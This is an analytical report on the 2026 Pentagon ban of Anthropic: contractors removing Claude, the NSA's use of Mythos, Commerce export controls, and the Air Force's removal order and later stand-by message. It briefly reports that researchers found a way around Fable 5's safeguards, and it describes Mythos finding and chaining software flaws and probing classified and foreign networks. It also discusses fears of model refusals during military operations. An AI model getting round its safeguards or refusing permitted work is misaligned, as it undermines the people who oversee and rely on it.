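Staff and contractors gave Reuters a different account in March. One contractor said the Pentagon's career technology staff "hate this move" because they had only just made military users comfortable with AI. Some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude, and one official said colleagues had gone back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. The two accounts could both be true, since a volunteer trying out a new model risks little, while a developer who has built months of work around Claude may lose it. Nearly everyone on both sides spoke anonymously and had a view of the ban to defend.

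On 20 March Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Two months later, Bloomberg described the wider military as still relying on Claude there.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put other companies' AI on its classified networks. The U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" on networks for secret data and on the most classified systems. The Pentagon did not mention Anthropic, but it promised to avoid "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier.

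The list makes the replacement look further along than it was, because permission to put a model on a network is only an early step in replacing the one already there. Some of the companies were also still settling their contracts, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026), and the department gave no date for when any of the models would be available. Not every company on the list was a new rival to Claude, either, since Michael himself described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies.

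Officials told the New York Times that by mid-August close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude for Government, the version adapted for classified networks, had switched to other companies' models. They also said the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven altogether, less than three months after Bloomberg described heavy reliance on Claude there.

If the officials were right, the Pentagon did in under six months what some people had expected to take a year or more. That is believable, since it had strong orders from the top and had started bringing in other suppliers early. But the figure is hard to assess because the officials did not give the number of systems or say whether the new models worked as well. A percentage of systems counts a little-used search tool the same as a major intelligence platform. A system could count as switched once it had a new model,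 even if its users were still rebuilding their prompts and workflows. The figure also left out Mythos, Anthropic's newer model line, which the NSA was using on an "experimental" basis.

An official also told the Times that the Pentagon had integrated a new version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. This shows that the department can now add a model quickly, but it is weak evidence about replacing Claude. Google was already a supplier, and *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) had reported the addition of other Gemini versions in April. Adding another version from an approved supplier should take far less work than rebuilding Maven around a different company's model.

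### Claude in contractors' products

The officials' August figure concerned military systems, so contractors could still have been using Claude to write software for weapons even if all of those systems had switched. The Air Force was trying to end this contractor use by 1 September.

In the San Francisco case, the government did not dispute that contractors supplied products that contained Claude or were made with it, "to various degrees". It also did not dispute that many contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Anthropic after the February announcements. In June the Industry Trade Associations (2026), a group of four that included TechNet, told the court that many of their members used Claude in government products or to help create them. But the associations did not say how many members were affected, or name a weapon or control system that would stop working without Claude.

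Microsoft (2026) told the court on 10 March that it had integrated Anthropic's technology into products it offered the Pentagon, and that some suppliers used it as a "foundational layer" of their own products. Removing it would mean finding every use, rebuilding the product and confirming that the new version still met the contract. Where no good substitute existed, a supplier might have to ask for a changed contract or a waiver. Microsoft warned that immediate changes could hamper American forces.

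Microsoft was arguing for a pause in the ban and was a business partner of Anthropic, so it had reasons to emphasize the difficulty. It complained in part that contractors had no transition period, although Davies's first memo had just given them 180 days. Its description of the work is still plausible, because it matches what Palantir faced with Maven. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, acknowledged in Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) that his company's products were "integrated with Anthropic" and said they would probably work with other models in the future.

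Lockheed Martin, one of the largest weapons makers, received the Air Force's removal letter but expected much less trouble. A spokesperson told the Times that the company expected "minimal impacts" because it did not rely on a single language model for any part of its work. The spokesperson did not name Anthropic or say that Lockheed had stopped using Claude. A company can use Claude heavily and still manage without it if it has other models available. The statement also covers only Lockheed's own business, and smaller suppliers may have had fewer alternatives.

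Lockheed also had little to gain from complaining publicly about an order from its biggest customer. The Times found contractors generally reluctant to discuss the ban, so their silence is poor evidence that removal was easy. The Pentagon may have better evidence. By March it had ordered contractors, including major defense firms, to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic, but those reports do not appear to be public.

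Contractors also had to guess how long the ban would last. Reuters reported that they were weighing whether to move quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it if the Pentagon lifted the ban.

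## The NSA's use of Mythos during the ban

By 19 April 2026, while contractors were working out how to remove Claude, the National Security Agency (NSA) had started using Mythos, a new and more powerful Anthropic model. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence and helps defend the US military's own networks. Less than seven weeks earlier, Hegseth had formally found that Anthropic's products were a risk to national security systems.

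### What Mythos can do

The first version, Mythos Preview, is a general-purpose model, but it is unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how an attacker could use them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, describes how, in a few weeks, the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

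One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had reached five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The developers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

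Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of large technology companies and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic also said it had been discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials.

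The NSA had a use for both fixing software flaws and exploiting them. If Mythos found a mistake in a firewall program that the US Air Force and a foreign ministry both run, the NSA could help the Air Force repair its copies or use the mistake to get into the ministry's network. The New York Times reported in August that senior NSA officials had argued that finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far more difficult without Mythos.

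### How the NSA got access

The White House was discussing Mythos with Anthropic within days of the announcement. On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quoted an administration official who said there was progress with the White House but none with the Pentagon, and that every other agency wanted to use Anthropic. A second official accused the company of using a "cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", but admitted that this was working.

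Three days later, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* was the first report that an agency within the Pentagon already had the model. Two unnamed sources said the NSA was using Mythos Preview. Only one of them said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too, and later reports are mostly about the NSA. It was unclear what the NSA was doing with the model. Other organizations were mostly using it to scan their own systems for weaknesses.

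Most of the Pentagon was worse off. It could still use Claude, but on older terms that both sides considered too restrictive, and it no longer got the latest updates, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). By then, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation. One source called the guidance a way to "save face and bring em back in."

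White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Amodei on 17 April. On 23 May the Times reported that Wiles had authorized the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the designation. The report, which was mainly about a shortage of computer chips, also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026).

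A shortage of newer chips made Mythos harder to replace. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require data centers with liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. Intelligence agencies run their classified models mainly on separate Amazon networks, which did not have enough of these chips. Mythos ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not cover the NSA, so the agency would have needed a separate agreement to use ChatGPT.

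Wiles's decision is therefore only partial evidence that Mythos was better than its rivals. The NSA might have wanted Mythos anyway, but in May it could not easily have chosen the newest OpenAI model instead. The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips, but Congress still had to consent, and new classified data centers would take even longer. If a lack of chips was the main reason for the exception, the case for the exception would weaken once the chips arrived.

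The same officials described a classified contract that Anthropic and the government were finalizing. It left out the phrase "any lawful use", the Pentagon's central demand in the February dispute, and included a provision to prevent the model's use on Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies. The final terms may differ from those the Times reported.

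Even so, under the reported terms, the White House was prepared to accept, for an agency inside the Pentagon, a limit much like one of the two that Hegseth had refused. It could do so without giving up much, because the law already forbids the NSA to gather intelligence inside the United States and tightly restricts what it may collect on Americans abroad. Michael had made a similar point when he said that domestic surveillance was not the Pentagon's business, but he had concluded that the contract therefore did not need to mention it, while White House officials treated much the same fact as a reason to accept the limit.

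By early June about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to adapt Mythos and support its use, according to a Financial Times report based on anonymous sources. Accounts of that report differ on whether the agency was already using Mythos to attack foreign networks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the agency was using it in offensive operations, perhaps against China or Iran. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency first used Mythos on its own systems, then on Microsoft's, and was now exploring offensive uses. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) treats active missions as unconfirmed.

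The more cautious versions fit better with what officials told the Times in August. The officials described tests of whether Mythos could get into highly protected foreign networks, and a search for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. That work goes well beyond scanning one's own computers, but it doesn't prove that an attack took place.

### The June memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company could prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Michael had said he feared similar actions from Anthropic, which the memorandum does not name.

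In the same memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that had "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his policy. The order also covers subcontractors. But agency heads may set up a process for waivers where a relationship is "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security". A waiver can last no more than a year and must come with closer oversight and measures to reduce the risk. It can cover testing and evaluation, sharing threat intelligence, urgent operational needs and other critical work. The agency head must personally report each waiver in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

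Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* describes the waiver as covering the NSA's use of Mythos. It also reports that experts immediately connected the memorandum to Anthropic. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, said there was "no other interpretation". He thought the memorandum might give the government a second chance to cancel Anthropic's contracts if it lost in court. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, thought that was unlikely to succeed legally and that officials were mainly trying to reduce their dependence on single suppliers and prepare for the next dispute.

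The waiver does not establish what authority the NSA had been relying on. It is an exception to the memorandum's own rule about ending contracts, and the agency had been using Mythos for more than six weeks before Trump signed it. Trump also did not say that a waiver would override the § 4713 designation, which was still in force. Small Wars Journal called the arrangement "legally murky". Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, could have granted the NSA one of the temporary exemptions in her March memo, since its work plausibly met her strict test. But no such exemption appears to be public, and Wiles is the only official publicly linked to the decision.

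It is also unclear who would sign a waiver for the NSA. Under the memorandum, Hegseth signs waivers for military systems and the director of national intelligence signs them for the intelligence agencies' systems, but the NSA is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. If the decision fell to Hegseth, he would have had to tell the White House personally that his department needed Anthropic, which he had called a threat to the department.

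### The export controls

A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department cut off Mythos for separate reasons. Anthropic had just launched two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its launch post described Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that the company had "made safe for general use". At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department forbidding it to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States.

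Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which officials privately tell a company that it now needs a license to export a particular product. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans whom the order did not cover.

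The discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards apparently prompted the order. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had told White House officials that day that researchers had found one. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, would not confirm this to members of Congress. He told them that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported.

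In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had described only a narrow trick, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws without any trick. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be transparent and grounded in technical facts. Commerce's letter gave no details, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the danger justified the order.

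The Commerce Department's dispute with Anthropic was separate from the Pentagon's. Hegseth complained that Anthropic put too many limits on a military customer, whereas Commerce worried that the company's limits on the public could fail. The two departments also used different legal powers. Commerce controlled who could receive two particular models, while the Pentagon was excluding a supplier from its own purchases and its contractors' work. Commerce did not call Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon's designation did not prevent the company from selling to foreigners.

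Hegseth nonetheless treated the order as support for his position. The next day he wrote on X, "Three months ago, @DeptofWar kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever", according to Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon*. This was wrong, since the NSA was using Mythos in June and Bloomberg had reported two weeks earlier that the military was still relying on Claude in Maven. Tillipman said the export order did not change the law in Anthropic's two lawsuits, but that either side might use it, the government to portray the company as risky and Anthropic to show that officials were singling it out.

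At first the order did not seem to affect the NSA, which had been using the earlier Preview version. But some analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose access, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A second person said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. An official told the Economist's defense editor that the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own systems to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. These accounts are compatible if different parts of the NSA had access under different arrangements, but none fully explains why an order about foreigners affected an American agency.

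Michael had warned that Anthropic might cut the military off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic did withdraw a model, and part of the NSA lost access to it, so the dependence he worried about was real. But the company acted because another government department had ordered it to restrict access, and it was trying to get the order lifted. A contract guaranteeing "all lawful uses" would not have prevented the interruption. An earlier model already installed on a classified network might have, which could be why some of the NSA's access survived.

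The loss came during a dispute in Washington over what Mythos had done for the agency. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, cited the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, as saying that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. An official told the Economist's editor that Warner had misunderstood a red-team exercise. The Associated Press then quoted one unnamed official's narrower account, that Mythos had found flaws in classified systems within hours. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes this account from Warner's because the official did not say that Mythos had exploited the flaws in that time. Even the narrower account helps to explain why the NSA did not want to give up the model.

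In a letter of 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter cited "significant progress" in talks with the company. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The Pentagon's designation remained in place, as did the order to remove Anthropic's products by 29 September.

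### Was the Pentagon contradicting itself?

Axios wrote in its first report on the NSA that the military was broadening its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that those tools threatened national security. That is mostly right, but the government's lawyers mainly argued that Anthropic might restrict or alter its models when the military needed them, not that its software was badly made. Because that argument is about the supplier, it applies to Mythos as well as to Claude. The government was still making this argument on 19 May, a month after Axios's report and four days before the Times reported Wiles's decision.

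Not every government use of Mythos contradicted the Pentagon. In July, sources said the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was using the model to look for flaws in government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*). Hegseth's finding did not bind that agency, which is outside the Pentagon. The NSA's use also does not show that Hegseth was insincere in March, because Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos. The White House also seems to have made the exception over the Pentagon's objections, or at least without its enthusiasm. It would be fairer to say that the administration had two policies than that Hegseth held two incompatible beliefs. But the NSA answers to Hegseth, and his department kept defending the finding without publicly explaining the exception.

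Officials told the Times in August that the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis, although the Pentagon was not allowing Claude for intelligence analysis or for writing code. The best defense of this arrangement is that a small group of specialists testing a model under supervision is different from an entire military relying on it. If Mythos refuses an instruction during a test, the team loses an afternoon and can try another tool, whereas a refusal during an air defense operation may lead to deaths. The defense is convincing on this point, and refusals during operations particularly concerned the D.C. Circuit judges who later sided with the Pentagon.

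The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to reconcile with Michael's other fear, that Anthropic was a "hostile party" that might tamper with its models. A red team that uses Mythos on classified networks exposes their weakest points to the model, and an agency that suspected sabotage should be especially unwilling to do that. Security agencies do handle software they distrust, but usually to study it. The NSA was using Mythos to study its own networks and foreign ones, with Anthropic's engineers on site to help.

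The Pentagon could argue that supervision and isolated networks made the NSA's use of Mythos safe enough, and they may well have. But then similar precautions might have been enough for some uses of Claude. Both supply chain statutes require the Pentagon to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the NSA arrangement is a fairly good example of such a measure. Its timing limited its value in court, because a judge has to rule on the facts as they stood earlier, as Shanahan noted of the June memorandum.

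The NSA's use of Mythos may also have been more than experimental. The agency had Anthropic engineers on site, was negotiating a contract to keep its access, and was looking for weaknesses in the networks of four foreign adversaries. A recently departed senior US official told the Times that shutting down the use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". If that was true, the NSA was already relying on the model or expected to do so soon. A former official who had recently left the administration said "Panic set in", and the Times reported that the Pentagon had cut itself off from a cyberweapon that might prove stronger than any before it.

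The Times did not name either speaker or say which agency either had worked for, so the two phrases might come from the same person. They are better evidence of how some insiders saw the problem than of how much the NSA would have lost. Shanahan expected openly available models with similar abilities within a few months at most. Those models would have given the NSA other tools, but its adversaries could have used them too.

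Contractors had no similar arrangement. A programmer at the engineering firm in the earlier example could not use Claude on an Air Force job even for a trial, while the NSA could run a more powerful Anthropic model against classified military systems. The firm would have needed a government official to make an exception for it under both Davies's March memo and Trump's June memorandum.

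## The Air Force's July order and its August message

The Air Force issued its own removal order on 21 May 2026, seven weeks after the Pentagon's second removal memo. Nobody has explained the delay. According to Breaking Defense, the order was less than a page long and referred to Davies's memo only as "the recent directive from the DoW CIO". The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the service's research arm, sent its contractors a notice on 9 July, another seven weeks later.

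The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) told contractors to search their systems for Anthropic's products, report what they found by 1 August, and remove all of it by 1 September. AFRL said it set the removal date 28 days before the Pentagon's deadline of 29 September because it needed "administrative processing time" to be sure of meeting that deadline and wanted to "facilitate any necessary modifications to your contract".

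If a company has agreed to deliver a product that depends on Claude, removing Claude may require a different technical approach, a later delivery date or more money. The company and the government then have to negotiate the contract change, and a contracting officer has to sign it. AFRL evidently expected some removals to need such changes and wanted time to finish the paperwork.

The margin also shows how little of the Pentagon's 180 days was left for the companies doing the work.

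| Period in 2026 | Stage | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April to 21 May | The Air Force prepares its order | 49 |
| 21 May to 9 July | AFRL prepares its notice | 49 |
| 9 July to 1 September | Contractors find, report and remove Anthropic products | 54 |
| 1 September to 29 September | AFRL's margin | 28 |

A contractor that first heard of the requirement from this notice had 23 days to complete its search and 54 days to finish everything. The trade associations had told the court in April that some members would need at least six months to replace Claude. Some of AFRL's contractors had longer, because the laboratory told anyone who had already answered "a prior notification" to ignore the July one. It is not clear how many companies had already answered or when AFRL first wrote to them.

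### The letter to the large contractors

The Air Force told the country's biggest military contractors in a mid-July letter to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, according to an August New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Air Force warned them that they risked losing all their business with the Pentagon if they missed the deadline.

The letter may have been AFRL's notice. Both have the same deadline, and a notice dated 9 July could have taken several days to reach the right person at a large company. The Times named Lockheed Martin as a recipient, and companies like it do research for AFRL as well as build weapons for the rest of the Air Force.

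These differences make it more likely that the letter was separate from AFRL's notice. AFRL was writing to its own contractors about any use of Anthropic's products, whereas the Times described a letter to the biggest companies about weapons and control systems. Breaking Defense quoted several passages of AFRL's notice but mentioned no threat to a company's other Pentagon business, a detail a reporter would be unlikely to leave out. Breaking Defense also described 1 September as AFRL's own date. If the large contractors got a different letter, other parts of the Air Force had also adopted that date. Nobody appears to have published the letter, so the question remains open. The question became more important in August, when the Air Force told the companies that had received the letter to stand by.

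### What contractors had to do

Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. The National Law Review's *The Government's Attempted Anthropic Ban* (2026), an article of advice to contractors published on 3 August, noted that different parts of a company often adopt AI tools independently. One team may use Claude to write software, another to draft proposals and a third to analyze data, and head office may have no list of these uses. The article advised companies to record which uses supported federal contracts and whether any involved sensitive government information.

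Claude is harder to find inside other companies' software. A document search tool, for example, may send each question to Claude and display the answer under the tool maker's brand. The contractor has to ask the maker which models it uses, and the maker may have to ask its own suppliers. Some platforms offer several models and let the customer switch Claude off, so removal may only require changing a setting. Otherwise, the contractor has to replace the tool or persuade its maker to change it.

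AFRL's wording covered products and services from Anthropic and its "affiliated offices or entities". Breaking Defense noted that taking an accurate inventory could be complicated. Contractors reported their results through an online form hosted by Microsoft. Microsoft had told the court in March that it had built Anthropic's technology into products it offered the Pentagon, so a careful contractor would have had to check its Microsoft software too.

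AFRL's wording was less clear about code that Claude had already written. A program that sends requests to Claude plainly uses an Anthropic service, and the contractor would have to change it. But if a programmer used Claude to write a function that now runs without it, the function is part of the contractor's own product. AFRL ordered the removal of "products and services provided by Anthropic", which does not obviously include such a function. Reporters read the order more broadly. Breaking Defense wrote of removing prohibited code, and the Times wrote that the Air Force had told contractors to expunge all Anthropic code. Under that reading, a company might have to rewrite working software without being sure which parts Claude had written.

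Contractors then had to answer in writing, often by signing a certification that they did not use a prohibited product in the work covered. The best account of this stage is Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), which the law firm published six days after AFRL's notice. It describes requests from across the Pentagon and does not single out the Air Force. The firm sells advice on such problems, but it had seen some of the forms and identifies specific defects in them.

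The requests differed in deadline, scope and wording, even between offices of the same agency. Some asked only whether a company currently used Anthropic's products, while others demanded a written commitment to remove them by a fixed date. Mayer Brown had seen one type of checkbox form so badly drafted that a contractor could arguably tick either box. Some requests went further than the contract required, or came under contracts that lacked the relevant supply chain clause.

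Several prime contractors added more variation by writing their own forms for subcontractors instead of passing on the government's wording. Some sent long questionnaires that also covered the subcontractor's vendors, any plans to adopt Anthropic's products later, and how quickly the subcontractor could remove them. Many of these ended with a reference to the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to lie to the federal government about something that matters to its decisions. The act does not criminalize honest mistakes, so a manager who overlooks a single subscription is in a much better position than one who signs a statement that the company has completed an audit, knowing that it has not.

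Some of these forms required more than the standard procurement clauses do. Under the clauses for the 2018 supply chain act, a contractor has to make a "reasonable inquiry", which means looking for information the company already has. It does not have to include an audit. Some prime contractors nevertheless asked their subcontractors to certify that they had carried out a comprehensive audit. Understandably, a prime contractor that vouches for its whole supply chain wants firm promises from everyone in it. But this shifted the risk onto smaller companies, which were less able to carry out the checks or refuse the request.

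Contractors could not be sure the ban was in force. Two days after AFRL's reporting deadline, the National Law Review published an article on how companies should prepare in case the restrictions "ultimately take effect". The article focused on Judge Lin's injunction and did not mention the § 4713 designation, which the D.C. Circuit had left in place. Mayer Brown covered both designations and noted that agencies were already enforcing the § 4713 one, so its reading was safer for contractors to follow.

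### One subcontractor, two forms

Suppose the engineering firm in the earlier example has two Air Force jobs, each for a different prime contractor. On the command-and-control job, its programmers used Claude until June and then switched to another tool. On a newer job, writing radar software, they have never used Claude. The supermarket team still uses Claude every day. The firm also rents a help-desk program and has asked its maker which AI model it contains, but the maker has not replied.

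In the same week in July, both prime contractors send the firm a form. The forms are invented, but they are modeled on the types Mayer Brown described.

The command-and-control contractor's form has a single line, on which the firm states that it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products in performing the contract. Its programmers stopped using them in June, so the firm can reasonably tick "does not". It might hesitate because the product still contains code that Claude helped write in the spring, but the form is in the present tense, and the firm can attach a sentence explaining when it stopped.

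On the form, the radar contractor can certify either that a comprehensive audit of its internal systems and its vendors found no Anthropic products, or that it has found some and is attaching a plan to remove all of them by 1 September. It cannot honestly certify the first, because its supermarket team uses Claude on the company's systems and its help-desk vendor has not answered. The second would commit it to taking Claude away from the supermarket team, although neither supply chain statute covers that team's work.

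The firm can therefore give a clean answer for the job on which it used Claude for months, but it could lose Claude altogether because of the job on which it never used it. This is because one form covers a contract and the other covers a company.

Mayer Brown advised a firm in such a case to choose neither box and write its own answer. That answer should name the radar contract and the systems the firm checked, state that it found no use of Claude on that work, and explain that the supermarket job falls outside the request. The firm should also ask the prime contractor for the legal basis of any wider demand before making a change it cannot undo. The advice is legally sound, but it assumes that the prime contractor will accept a letter in place of its form. A small firm with one radar contract may decide that giving up Claude is easier than arguing with its customer.

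Mayer Brown recommended that contractors keep records if removing Claude would raise their costs or delay their work, because they might later be able to claim a price adjustment. That claim would be easier to make if someone with authority had directed the change in writing. A contractor that removed Claude early because of a form that went beyond its contract might have to bear the cost itself.

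### The stand-by message

The government still gave no sign of a change on 30 July, when Judge Lin heard final arguments in the San Francisco case. According to Parloff's running account of the hearing, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), she asked what agencies were doing with Anthropic's products. The government's lawyer, James Harlow, answered that the Pentagon was still winding down its use and was due to finish by 30 September, a day later than the date in Davies's memo. Harlow was describing the department's own use, so his answer does not show what the Air Force was planning for its contractors.

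About a month after the July letter, the Air Force wrote to contractors again and told them to "stand by". According to the Times, the message said "At this time, you are not required to remove" Anthropic's software from existing inventories. It covered any of the company's products and services that "interface with" systems and networks belonging to the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force. The Air Force warned that the outcome of litigation could lead it to reverse the guidance again.

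The wording leaves some doubt about which products the message covered. A program that runs on an Air Force network, or exchanges data with one, clearly interfaces with it. Claude Code on a programmer's laptop at the engineering firm may never connect to a military system, even if the programmer is writing software for one. Read literally, the message would let contractors keep Claude where it touched military networks but still make them remove it from their own offices, and it is hard to see why the Air Force would want that. The drafter was more probably repeating a description of the systems from the July letter and meant to pause the whole removal, though a cautious contractor would still have asked.

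The July order also required contractors to report their use of Anthropic's products, and the quoted sentence did not release them from that requirement. The reporting date in AFRL's notice, 1 August, had probably passed when the Air Force sent the message. If the large contractors had the same reporting date, many had presumably already told the Air Force where they used Claude.

The Air Force told contractors they did not have to remove products already in place. It did not say they could use Claude freely. The engineering firm could reasonably leave Claude in an existing Air Force product, but it would have taken a risk by relying on the message to start using Claude on a new one.

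### Suspended, but not rescinded

"Stand by" is an ordinary military instruction to wait and be ready to act, so it is much closer to suspending the July order than to rescinding it. A suspended order still exists, but contractors do not have to carry it out for the time being. If the Air Force had rescinded the order, it would have needed a new one to make contractors remove anything.

The rest of the known text also suggests that the Air Force had not abandoned the removal. "At this time" limits the relief to the present, and a warning about another reversal would make little sense if the removal had been canceled. "Suspended" is the most accurate description of what the Air Force did, although the message as quoted does not contain that word either.

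In the spring, by Mayrell's account, the government told Judge Lin that it had rescinded earlier guidance and directed contractors to reinstate Anthropic's services. That reversal may not have applied to the Pentagon, but it went further than the Air Force's August message, which did not tell contractors that had already removed Claude to restore it, or promise that they could keep it if they did.

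A suspension without an end date can have much the same effect as a cancellation. After 1 September, a contractor that was standing by had missed the original deadline with the Air Force's permission. The Air Force would then have had to set a new deadline, and removal would have taken just as long as before.

The Air Force could pause its own order, but it could not cancel Davies's memo or the § 4713 designation, because both came from above it in the Pentagon. Its message also did not remove the clauses for the 2018 supply chain act from contracts that contained them. Under federal procurement rules, only a contracting officer can change a contract, and it is unclear whether one signed the message. A contractor that had signed a certification promising to remove Claude would have been wise to get a written release before breaking that promise.

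Subcontractors were in an even weaker position. The Times reported that the Air Force sent the message to the large companies that had received the July letter. The engineering firm would have learned of it only if its prime contractors passed it on. Even then, the firm had made its promises to them, not the Air Force, so it would have had to wait for each prime contractor to withdraw or change its form. A supplier that had received the April notice, *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), had no reason to stop the removal until General Atomics wrote again.

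Companies that had heard only from AFRL faced a similar uncertainty. If AFRL's notice was the letter the Times described, the Air Force had told them to stand by too. If the large contractors had received a separate letter, a small research company might still have been working toward 1 September while Lockheed Martin was not.

The warning about litigation was practical because both of Anthropic's cases were close to a decision. Judge Lin had finished hearing arguments on 30 July. Jones Walker reported that the D.C. Circuit judges had added a second Anthropic petition to their case in June and allowed further written arguments until 3 August. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A contractor reading the message in mid-August therefore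 had to plan for a ruling that could come any day and might revive the July order.

### The Pentagon's reply

When the Times asked about the apparent reversal, an unnamed Pentagon official said the Air Force's new guidance was temporary and the department-wide mandate to purge Anthropic was absolute. The official did not give a reason for the guidance or say when it would end.

The two halves of that answer are compatible in principle. The Air Force had chosen 1 September to make sure it met the department's deadline of 29 September, so it could drop its own date without changing the department's. Contractors would then have had roughly six more weeks from the middle of August. But in the public part of its message, the Air Force did not mention 29 September and told contractors only that removal was not required for now. A contractor that stopped work on that basis could not have removed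 Claude immediately if the Air Force had reinstated the requirement in late September. AFRL had said in July that it needed four weeks just for its own processing. If the mandate was absolute and the deadline was still 29 September, the Air Force would have had to restart the removal very quickly.

Pentagon officials did not regard the ban as over. On 3 September, after another ruling by Judge Lin, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and for the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military, in a post included in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The post is good evidence that the Air Force had not lifted the designation, which it had no power to do. It does not settle whether Air Force contractors had to resume removing Claude, because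 Michael did not mention the July order or the stand-by message.

### How much rests on one copy

The public account of the message depends on a single copy that the Times saw. The full text does not appear to be public, nor does the signer's name or office. Law firms had written at length about the ban and the forms that followed it, but no law firm or contractor seems to have published a copy of the message. The exact date is unknown, but the Air Force most likely sent it in the first half of August, since the Times placed it within a month of the mid-July letter and the Inquirer republished the Times article on 16 August.

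There is little reason to doubt that the message was real, since the Times quoted it directly and the Pentagon official who was asked about it explained its status without denying that the Air Force had sent it. The missing text could have included a new date, the names of the officials who approved the change, or the exact products the Air Force had in mind. The Times only paraphrased the warning about litigation, so it is unclear whether the Air Force named a particular case or was guarding against any ruling.

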